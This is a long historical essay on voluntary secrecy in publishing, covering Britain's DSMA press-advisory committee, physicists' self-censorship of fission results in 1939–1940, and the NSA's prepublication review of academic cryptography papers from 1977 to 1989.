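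The New York Times was publishing the same material, so the Guardian could not have kept it secret alone. In late July the Guardian began asking for advice and leaving out some highly sensitive details. According to the DPBAC's minutes for May 2014, the advice also reached the New York Times because the Guardian coordinated its stories with foreign partners. The committee thus gained some influence over a newspaper outside its authority. The Guardian's deputy editor joined the committee that spring.

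The Guardian faced further threats even after it began taking the committee's advice. About three months later, in October 2013, the prime minister, David Cameron, implied that the government might use injunctions and D-notices as "tougher measures". The committee decided that his office needed a briefing on how the system worked.

The Ministry of Defence then commissioned a review, and the press members complained that it was not open enough about how it chose the reviewers. The review, led by the academic Anthony Forster, found strong support for a voluntary system. In 2015 the government accepted most of its recommendations, including a broader membership, but refused an independent chair, arguing that the committee might turn from an adviser into an arbitrator. The Conservative MP Anthony Barber had raised a similar objection in 1967, when Wilson was considering a court of appeal for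 disputed stories. Barber argued that such a court would be useless if its rulings were not binding, and would end the voluntary system if they were.

### The Afghan data breach

In early 2022 someone working for the Ministry of Defence mistakenly released a spreadsheet with the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals by the Taliban. The ministry discovered in August 2023 that the data was circulating online. A journalist who knew about the breach consulted the DSMA Committee's secretary and accepted his advice not to publish, according to the committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025).

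The ministry went to court anyway. On 1 September 2023 a judge banned anyone in the world from disclosing the breach or the existence of the order. The High Court's *Sealed order* (2025) warned that offenders could face prison, fines or the seizure of their assets. The committee's acting chairman, a defence official, later said that the ministry had applied for an ordinary injunction and that the judge had imposed the stricter "super-injunction" himself. The secretary had no part in the application.

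The ministry had a serious reason to want more than advice, because one journalist's silence would not stop others from publishing, and a single report might have alerted the Taliban to the list. The acting chairman said that the order gave the government time to move most of those potentially at risk to safety. But the order also protected the ministry from scrutiny of its own mistake, and it lasted until 15 July 2025. Labour's defence spokesman received a copy at the start of his first briefing in December 2023, but other members of the later Labour cabinet heard of the breach only after taking office. The privacy regulator said that secrecy had prevented it from investigating independently (Hersey, 2025, *Secrecy stopped Afghan data breach investigation, UK privacy watchdog reports*).

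The order bound everyone, including the journalist who had followed the advice. The case suggests that the government relies on persuasion when it can tolerate some risk of publication, and goes to court when it thinks even one refusal would be unacceptable.

### Online publishers and foreign platforms

The committee's advice works only if someone decides what to publish and is willing to take a call from the secretary. Social media companies say they do not edit what their users post. In an interview for Allison's *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, Dodds said he had approached several of them and they understood the system, but the idea never reached more senior people at the companies. The committee has seats for digital-only publishers, but its minutes for 2025 and 2026 record no agreement with any platform. The committee also has no influence over foreign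 websites.

The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) record that military personnel at sensitive sites, including the Faslane submarine base, had uploaded their running routes to the fitness app Strava. A journalist noticed, and Dodds advised against publishing anything that could reveal ways into the sites. The advice could keep a newspaper from drawing attention to the routes, but anyone who knew where to look could still find them.

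In the other case, a government department feared that a documentary about the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury would reveal classified decontamination methods. The department considered the matter too sensitive to explain even to the secretary, so he could not advise the producers. It then turned out that military personnel had filmed the footage and it had been online for about eight years. Channel 4 broadcast the programme.

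British silence can still serve a purpose after a story has been published abroad. In 2014 a Foreign Office official told the committee that an American report naming a British hostage would attract little notice, while a British one would start a search for details of the hostage's family. That argument works for people whom a local audience might harm or harass, but it is much weaker for a military secret that a foreign government can read about in the New York Times.

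Journalists may also be consulting the committee less. It received 52 requests for advice between October 2025 and April 2026, compared with about 126 enquiries and requests in the six months to May 2014. Only 19 of the 52 came from the media, according to the DSMA Committee (2026), and 14 were questions about the system itself. Dodds told the committee that fewer requests now concerned substantive issues. Members had suggested a year earlier that the press paid less attention to lower-profile deployments than it had to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when requests were most frequent. This could explain part of the fall. The figures do not include editors who had a sensitive story but did not contact the committee.

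Dodds told the Australian officials that about 90 percent of British media complied with the notices. This is the committee's own estimate, and it depends on who counts as the media. Some small outlets have never followed the committee's advice. One of them, Declassified UK, went against the committee's wishes by naming an army officer who had drafted a crisis plan for the government of Cameroon.

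### Details, whole stories and insiders

The best argument for the system is that it can keep sensitive details out of a story without stopping its publication. In June 2025 Palestine Action activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton, and journalists then photographed weak points in the fences around RAF airfields. On the secretary's advice, an editor published the story without the names and locations of the airfields or the weak sections of fence. Readers still learned that the bases were poorly protected, which an injunction would probably have kept from them.

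But the advice sometimes stops a story from being published. Also in 2025, the secretary advised a journalist to omit the intelligence methods behind a failed case against two men accused of spying for China, and the article never appeared. Another abandoned story concerned an army unit on standby in case armed police stopped work over a colleague's murder trial. The DSMA Committee's minutes for April 2025 mention a fear that early publication would inflame tensions. That is a reason for caution, but it has more to do with public order than with military secrets. The possible use of soldiers to replace police is also the sort of policy that editors in 1912 wanted to remain free to discuss.

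Critics see a small circle of insiders making such choices. Officials and senior editors meet twice a year at the Ministry of Defence, which also pays the secretary, and they hold an annual dinner. According to the minutes of the Australian briefing, the ministry's press office regards the secretary as a "brother-in-arms". Dodds also said that the public interest was "of no concern when issuing advice", but the committee leaves that judgement to editors, and the Sunday Telegraph once named an SAS sergeant against advice on public interest grounds. More troublingly, he said that confidentiality could be set aside if the credibility of the secretary and the system was at stake, that the threshold was "in the mind of the duty adviser", and that no governance documents existed.

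The committee has shown some independence. In 2013 its secretary opposed closer ties with the ministry's press operation because they could compromise the confidentiality the system relies on. The committee's minutes are public, and much of the evidence against it comes from them. Even so, nobody on the committee represents readers, who usually have no way of knowing that a story has been held back.

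### Why Australia's system fell out of use

The closeness that critics dislike may also keep the British system going. Australia introduced a similar system in 1952, after years of British and American pressure. It too had a joint committee with a press majority, but the government classified the system's existence. According to Brand's *The D-Notice System and the Question of Trust*, only senior executives saw the notices, so the journalists who were supposed to avoid certain subjects often did not know the system existed.

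In 1967 a magazine outside the D-notice scheme exposed it. By then journalists suspected that the government was using security as an excuse to hide embarrassments. In 1973 the National Times described Australia's signals intelligence agency, whose existence an American magazine had already revealed. The D-notice on the agency could no longer conceal it from foreign governments, but could still conceal it from Australians who had not read the American report.

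The Australian government cut the number of notices from seven to four and declassified them. This seemed to help for a time. Then in 1979 the government announced fines or prison for publishing information about the domestic security service, and the Sydney Morning Herald carried a warning that this could jeopardise voluntary censorship. The committee last met in 1982. The National Archives of Australia's *D Notices* (2020) lists the notices in force from that year, one of which still concerned the whereabouts of Vladimir and Evdokia Petrov, Soviets who had defected in 1954. When the press reported a scandal at the foreign intelligence service in 1994, most news editors said they had not known about the system or what its notices covered.

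Brand attributes the collapse of the Australian system to a loss of trust on both sides. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because British journalists had similar reasons for distrust after 1967 and 1987, and their system survived. It may have survived because journalists had a practical use for it. Even when they distrusted ministers, they could ask the secretary about a particular paragraph and often publish the rest. The Australian committee, by contrast, met only a handful of times in its first decade and kept its notices out of newsrooms.

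After police raids on Australian journalists in 2019, a parliamentary committee proposed bringing back parts of the system. Officials from several agencies attended Dodds's briefing in 2022. One police official wrote afterwards that the British system worked because of a relationship with the media "built over decades", which Australia no longer had.

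## Physicists and the secrecy of nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In 1939 and 1940 physicists asked one another to withhold results on nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. Officials made the requests to journalists in the British and American press schemes, but the physicists acted before any government had shown much interest in their subject. Fission promised a new source of power and possibly a bomb, which makes it an early case of dual-use research, meaning research with peaceful value whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. The first attempt at secrecy collapsed in April 1939 after a laboratory in Paris refused to join. The second began a year later and kept important American results out of print until 1946.

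### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Late in 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can break in two when a neutron strikes it. A single break, or fission, releases a great deal of energy for one atom but far too little to be useful. Useful amounts of energy require each fission to cause others, which can happen only if the breaking nucleus releases neutrons that strike more uranium.

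Some of those neutrons escape, and other atoms absorb some. If a fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them cause another fission, each fission leads to k = ν × p more. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. With k = 2, one fission becomes about 10²⁴ after 80 doublings, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

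How hard it would be to achieve a chain reaction therefore depended on ν. If ν was 2, half the neutrons would have to cause another fission to keep the reaction going. If it was 3.5, about 29 percent would be enough. At the start of 1939, nobody knew the value of ν, or even whether fission released neutrons.

### Szilard's proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on interviews and the participants' papers, reports that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the reactions he then had in mind, which did not involve fission.

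By January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi called the chance of a chain reaction remote, putting it at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a 10 percent chance of dying is not remote.

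On 2 February Szilard wrote a very tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. Szilard explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, but said he was writing only because there was a remote possibility that he would need to send a cable later. He did not ask Joliot to hold anything back.

Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too. He said he was studying uranium, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy, so Joliot had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if the French waited. When weeks passed without a cable from Szilard, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

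Szilard had meanwhile borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it to show that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group found the same thing with a different experiment, and the Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the journal Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi in Washington and pressed for secrecy. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

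While Fermi and Szilard were still in Washington, they learned that Joliot's team had just reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer anything to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He also argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree to withhold his results, because the Americans would see his while he could not see theirs. Excluding a holdout can work if he needs the others' results, but it was unlikely to work on Joliot, who could measure the number himself and did so within weeks. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

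Szilard's friends did not wait for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist close to Halban, cabled Paris. He proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and the physicist Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac.

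Blackett and another British physicist, John Cockcroft, promptly promised their support, and the organisers expected Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. John Tate, the editor of the Physical Review, joined the effort, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The organisers now mainly needed the French to agree.

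### Joliot's refusal

Around 5 April the French team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie Institution. Szilard replied that Roberts had seen only "delayed" neutrons, which nuclear fragments release some seconds after fission, and that this finding was harmless. Joliot answered that he favored publishing now.

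A second news release, from Science Service on 16 March, may have done more damage. It wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. Weart thinks Joliot's team very likely saw it. If so, they had reason to believe that the secret was out and that the Americans were getting the credit.

Joliot explained himself in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the question. He added that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained clearly how much energy fission might release. He wrote that these were his only reasons.

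The recollections that Weart collected suggest other reasons for the refusal. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in science, and his team thought nuclear power was a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. They might also have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power if a rival published first. A scientist explaining a refusal to a colleague would naturally leave out the concern about money, so the longer list of reasons is probably closer to the truth.

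Joliot was right that journalists had begun covering fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the magazine Science News Letter had mentioned fission in connection with explosives on 11 February, though only to play down the danger. He was also right that the proposed agreement left out important laboratories. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, and German physicists could also look for neutrons.

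But he overestimated how many rivals he had. He and Fermi both assumed that physicists everywhere were working hard on the question, but Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment. In the holdout calculation, waiting looks less worthwhile as the number of actors grows, so scientists who overestimate their competition can break a pact that a small group might have kept.

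A misunderstanding also affected Pegram's decision. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already spread. According to Szilard, Goldhaber knew only because Szilard had told him in confidence. Pegram decided that Columbia should publish, and its papers appeared in the Physical Review of 15 April.

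### What the April paper set off

On 22 April Nature published the French team's estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. German physicists reacted within days. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which arranged a conference for 29 April. The physicist who headed the conference then banned exports of uranium compounds. When war began in September, according to Badash and colleagues, Germany was the only world power with a military office devoted entirely to the military uses of fission.

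In Britain, the physicist George Thomson alerted his government. On 26 April the minister responsible for coordinating defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. The Belgian mining company had little in stock, but its president agreed to tell Britain about any unusual interest in uranium.

The timing leaves little doubt that the French paper prompted these steps. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous and says it had come within an inch of success. That is probably too generous to the plan, because Joliot's agreement would have kept only one number out of print, in a field where German physicists were already active. In June Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published an article explaining that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. Withholding the French paper might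 have delayed the German programme by some months, but it would have delayed the British one as well.

Szilard had not given up, and in July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions and that it might be possible later to establish "a sort of second line of defense". Those questions arose in the spring of 1940, when American physicists found that carbon could serve in a reactor and that a reactor could produce plutonium. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than tonnes of uranium. None of these findings appeared in the journals.

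### The papers withheld in 1940

After war broke out, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it much as before. Szilard hoped that the US government would intervene. He and Albert Einstein had prompted President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard suggested to Briggs that a special fund might supplement the salaries of young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established their reputations.

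Briggs's committee left the matter to the scientists. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary. No official ordered silence or proposed a penalty for publishing.

Szilard started with his own work, a paper he finished in February 1940 with detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon. He sent it to the Physical Review but asked Tate to delay printing it. He also used the paper to press the government. Einstein warned, in a letter that reached Roosevelt, that it would be published unless someone held it up. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

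Anderson and Fermi had also been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, so a reactor of ordinary uranium needs a "moderator", a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a common form of carbon, could probably serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold it, and he did.

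In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for the Physical Review. Turner predicted that the common form of uranium, after absorbing neutrons in a reactor, would change in several steps into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard's reply implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, which was not yet true. Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

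Secrecy still depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time. On 15 June the Physical Review published a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step in Turner's sequence, but had seen no connection between their work and the fission problem. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

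### Breit's review committee

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner. In the spring of 1940, at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed a committee to control publication. The council set one up to cover every field of possible military interest, and Breit headed its subcommittee on uranium. Around June he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

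Smyth describes this prepublication review in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the US government released in August 1945. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the subcommittee and then told the editor what its members had decided. They approved harmless papers for publication and restricted sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

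Working through editors solved the problem that McMillan and Abelson had exposed. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so Breit could stop one even if its authors had never heard of Szilard and saw no danger in their results. He also needed the active cooperation of only a few editors, rather than every physicist in the country.

Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weisskopf had already offered to record priority and circulate papers to a limited group in March 1939, but he spoke for only a few refugees and was asking foreign rivals to trust one another. Breit had the National Research Council behind him and needed only American agreement, because Britain and France had already stopped publishing.

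The war also helped persuade people. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army as Breit's letters went out. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". It is therefore hard to know whether the same arrangement would have worked in peacetime.

In a telephone interview about the committee's beginnings, summarised in Weart's *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled giving his subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Three years later, Byron Price's office did name uranium when it warned newspapers not to write about atomic fission. Breit also left Szilard off the list of people he consulted, because some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard. That spring Briggs had tried to keep Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting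 on uranium on grounds of secrecy, according to *The Intellectual Migration*, although the secrets were largely their own results.

Smyth, who had worked on the uranium project himself, congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation" with a purely voluntary arrangement. Compliance was easier because, as he also noted, war work soon occupied most physicists and left the committee with almost nothing to review.

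Briggs, a federal official, sat on the uranium subcommittee, so Weart is not quite right that the physicists ran the review with no government participation. In November 1940 the government also gave Columbia a $40,000 contract for reactor research, so physicists had begun to depend on official money. Secrecy became compulsory only later. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from self-censorship to review through the journals, then to civilian government secrecy and finally military secrecy. He thinks even the failed campaign of 1939 helped by getting physicists to think about the problem.

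The papers reporting the discovery of plutonium reached the Physical Review in January and March 1941 but did not appear until April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) recounts that Tate, who had a list of 18 withheld papers, sought advice before publishing them. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, replied that neither an author nor an editor had any legal duty to consult anyone, but he warned that an article might breach the Espionage Act, so a prudent editor would ask first. A restraint that had begun without any legal threat was by then backed by one. The delay did not deprive the discoverers of recognition, as Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

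### Whether secrecy about carbon misled Germany

Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurements later in 1940 and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. In Weart's account, the physicist Walther Bothe had made an experimental error that Fermi's figure would have exposed.

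More recent research gives a different explanation. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) reports that Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any Fermi had considered. Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, so this graphite really was unsuitable, and giving it up was a rational decision in the circumstances. According to a summary of the research from the journal publisher EPJ, American manufacturers could make purer graphite from petroleum coke, while German manufacturers used coal, and scientists in both countries were still using incorrect values for carbon in 1942.

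This weakens Weart's claim but does not refute it. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he would have had a reason to blame impurities in his graphite rather than carbon itself. Szilard did blame impurities, and the Nuclear Museum credits him and his graphite suppliers with identifying the boron and reducing it. But the Germans would still have needed a purer raw material or a way to purify what they had, at a time when industry had other wartime demands to meet. Fermi's figure would have been a useful clue, but nobody can show that Germany would have acted on it.

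Secrecy also kept Fermi and Anderson's result from allied scientists. When France fell, Joliot's collaborators escaped to England still committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weart thinks the result could have led them to a different approach as well.

Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved less than Szilard hoped. In a wartime report, the German physicist Fritz Houtermans also predicted that plutonium would undergo fission and discussed the possibility of a bomb. *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) explains that Houtermans drew on the theory of fission that Bohr and John Wheeler had published in 1939. Withholding the paper could delay the idea in Germany, but a capable physicist could still reach it from the open literature.

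Grace also wrote a longer case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's summary, *New report*, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. The efforts may have made little difference in the end, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, but nobody in America could have counted on that in June 1940.

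## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1977–1989

In the late 1970s American academics began publishing encryption methods that their own government might be unable to break. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, had never had serious rivals outside government. Researchers first faced threats of prosecution and secrecy orders, but protests and legal doubts soon undermined these measures. The NSA's director then asked researchers to let the agency read their papers before publication.

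### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the agency

In older encryption systems, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must exchange safely beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which removes the need for that exchange. Each person has two related keys: a public key that anyone may use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that is the only way to decrypt it.

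Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised a practical version, known as RSA. A toy example starts with the primes 3 and 11. Their product, 33, and an exponent, 3, are public. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent, so real systems used primes large enough that nobody knew a practical way to factor their product.

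According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, even though the two men had found it without seeing classified material. The RSA researchers offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn that their existing ones were weak. It also worried that academics might stumble on principles used in American codes. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that such a discovery could do lasting damage, because some encryption machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War. But he also describes too much secrecy as dangerous, because businesses were starting to move money and records by computer and would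 be open to fraud and sabotage without good encryption. Hellman made much the same argument to Stanford's lawyers in 1977, when he called inadequate commercial cryptography itself a threat to national security.

### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms export rules, which covered encryption devices and technical data about them. Meyer signed as an ordinary member and gave his home address, but reporters from the journal Science discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

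The letter still changed how Hellman's group presented its work. Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had papers to present at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought they could legally go ahead, but told Hellman that the university could only defend him, not pay any fine or go to jail for him. He advised against letting the students speak, since the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

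The secrecy orders of 1978 came from the agency. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency can have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, learned by letter that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described his encryption device to anyone but federal agents. The letter did not give a reason for the order or say how long it would last.

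The other order covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three co-inventors planned to sell. Time reported that the scrambler cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consultancies, which they refused.

Both orders caused an outcry. The government withdrew Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director the previous summer, gave quite different explanations for the two orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. The committee did not accept this excuse, because the law gives the decision to the head of the agency.

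Inman had authorised the Nicolai order himself. According to a declassified NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's research and communications security staff opposed an order because Nicolai had used well-known techniques. The operations staff wanted one, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

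It is hard to see what either order could have protected. An inventor could also avoid the risk of an order by publishing without applying for a patent. Inman himself said there would have been no question of a secrecy order if Davida had simply published in an academic journal.

### Inman's turn to persuasion

The agency had little legal power over academic papers. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private researchers. It thought a prepublication review requirement might survive in court if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the first part of this advice and said it did not bind the NSA. In a public speech in January 1979, he acknowledged that some people thought the government had too much power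 over outside cryptology. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, quotes his reply: "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little."

An internal panel had given Inman the choice of doing nothing, seeking a new law or trying voluntary cooperation. He sought a law first. According to the NSA history that Stanford Magazine cites, his bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to lift Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom. Inman therefore favored persuasion largely because he could not get a law.

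Inman also tried to understand the researchers. He visited Stanford, Berkeley and several companies to find out why anyone outside government wanted strong encryption, and learned that computer scientists expected businesses to need it. Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects he should avoid, and they would not tell him, whereas Inman at least offered to discuss the problem.

The agency also had influence through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic work, had agreed in 1977 to send the NSA relevant proposals for technical comment. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results or cut off his money, and said he would not accept its funds "in the present climate".

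The NSF gave him the grant that December on the condition that he let the foundation review any results that might need to be classified and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest. The dispute happened while the NSA was asking academics for voluntary cooperation, and it is unlikely to have reassured them about the consequences of refusing.

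### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response to Inman's call for a dialogue. The NSF paid for it. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived.

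At the first meeting, in March 1980, Schwartz suggested that members provisionally accept that public work on cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. They would have to take this on faith because he could not show them the evidence. In May they voted 7–1 to consider some system of prior restraint, without deciding whether to recommend it.

This was a weak basis for consent. The members did not seek or obtain security clearances. The government had held the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules for more than two years, but the members still had not received it in September. The House committee urged the NSA to give it to them and warned that any agreement had to protect constitutional rights.

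The group considered compulsory review but rejected it. Members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. A draft from autumn 1980 still had an element of compulsion, since a committee would have advised the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop a disputed paper. The group's final recommendation did not require authors or publishers to take part or to accept any proposed restriction.

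The NSA would choose the subjects for review after consulting the technical societies, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

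Gregory Breit's review of uranium papers in 1940 worked through journal editors, who could stop a paper even if its author saw no danger in it. The cryptographers' scheme relied on authors to submit their papers voluntarily, and a journal could publish a paper while the agency was still reading it. These differences made the scheme much easier for academics to accept, but also much less secure.

### Davida's dissent

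Davida was the only member to vote against the proposal, and in a minority report he argued against any restraints. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress in March 1980 that microprocessors made it possible to turn almost abstract ideas into encryption machines overnight. If so, a rule that restricted only applications would cover either a great deal of mathematics or very little that mattered.

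He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The scheme never became compulsory, but his concern was reasonable in 1981 because Inman had wanted a law only a few years earlier. In 1978 Inman had pointed to the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify privately developed ideas about nuclear weapons, as an example of the kind of authority the agency lacked.

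### How authors responded

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not describe what they changed.

Participation seems to have been substantial. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers equaled more than 45 percent of a year's output. But there is no count of the authors who published without asking. Some participants also gave up very little. MIT, for example, already sent the NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment.

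In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Landau presented the agreement as a loss of freedom for mathematicians, who had until then escaped the kind of controls physicists had known since Los Alamos. The NSA was not fully satisfied either. Because it received papers at the same time as the journals, it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. It expected this risk to grow as more people entered the field.

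The scheme probably prevented very little. Diffie, Hellman and the RSA researchers had published their main ideas before it existed. It did not cover foreign researchers, so an American author who withheld a result could not stop them from finding it. The programme in the International Association for Cryptologic Research's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, from an early cryptography workshop, lists speakers from West Germany, Sweden and Israel, and a talk on public-key cryptography in Britain.

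The harm Inman had feared was also slow to arrive. He later told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected. He attributed this to a lack of demand, not to researchers withholding work. One of the two disputed papers might have made a difference, but nothing in the public record suggests it.

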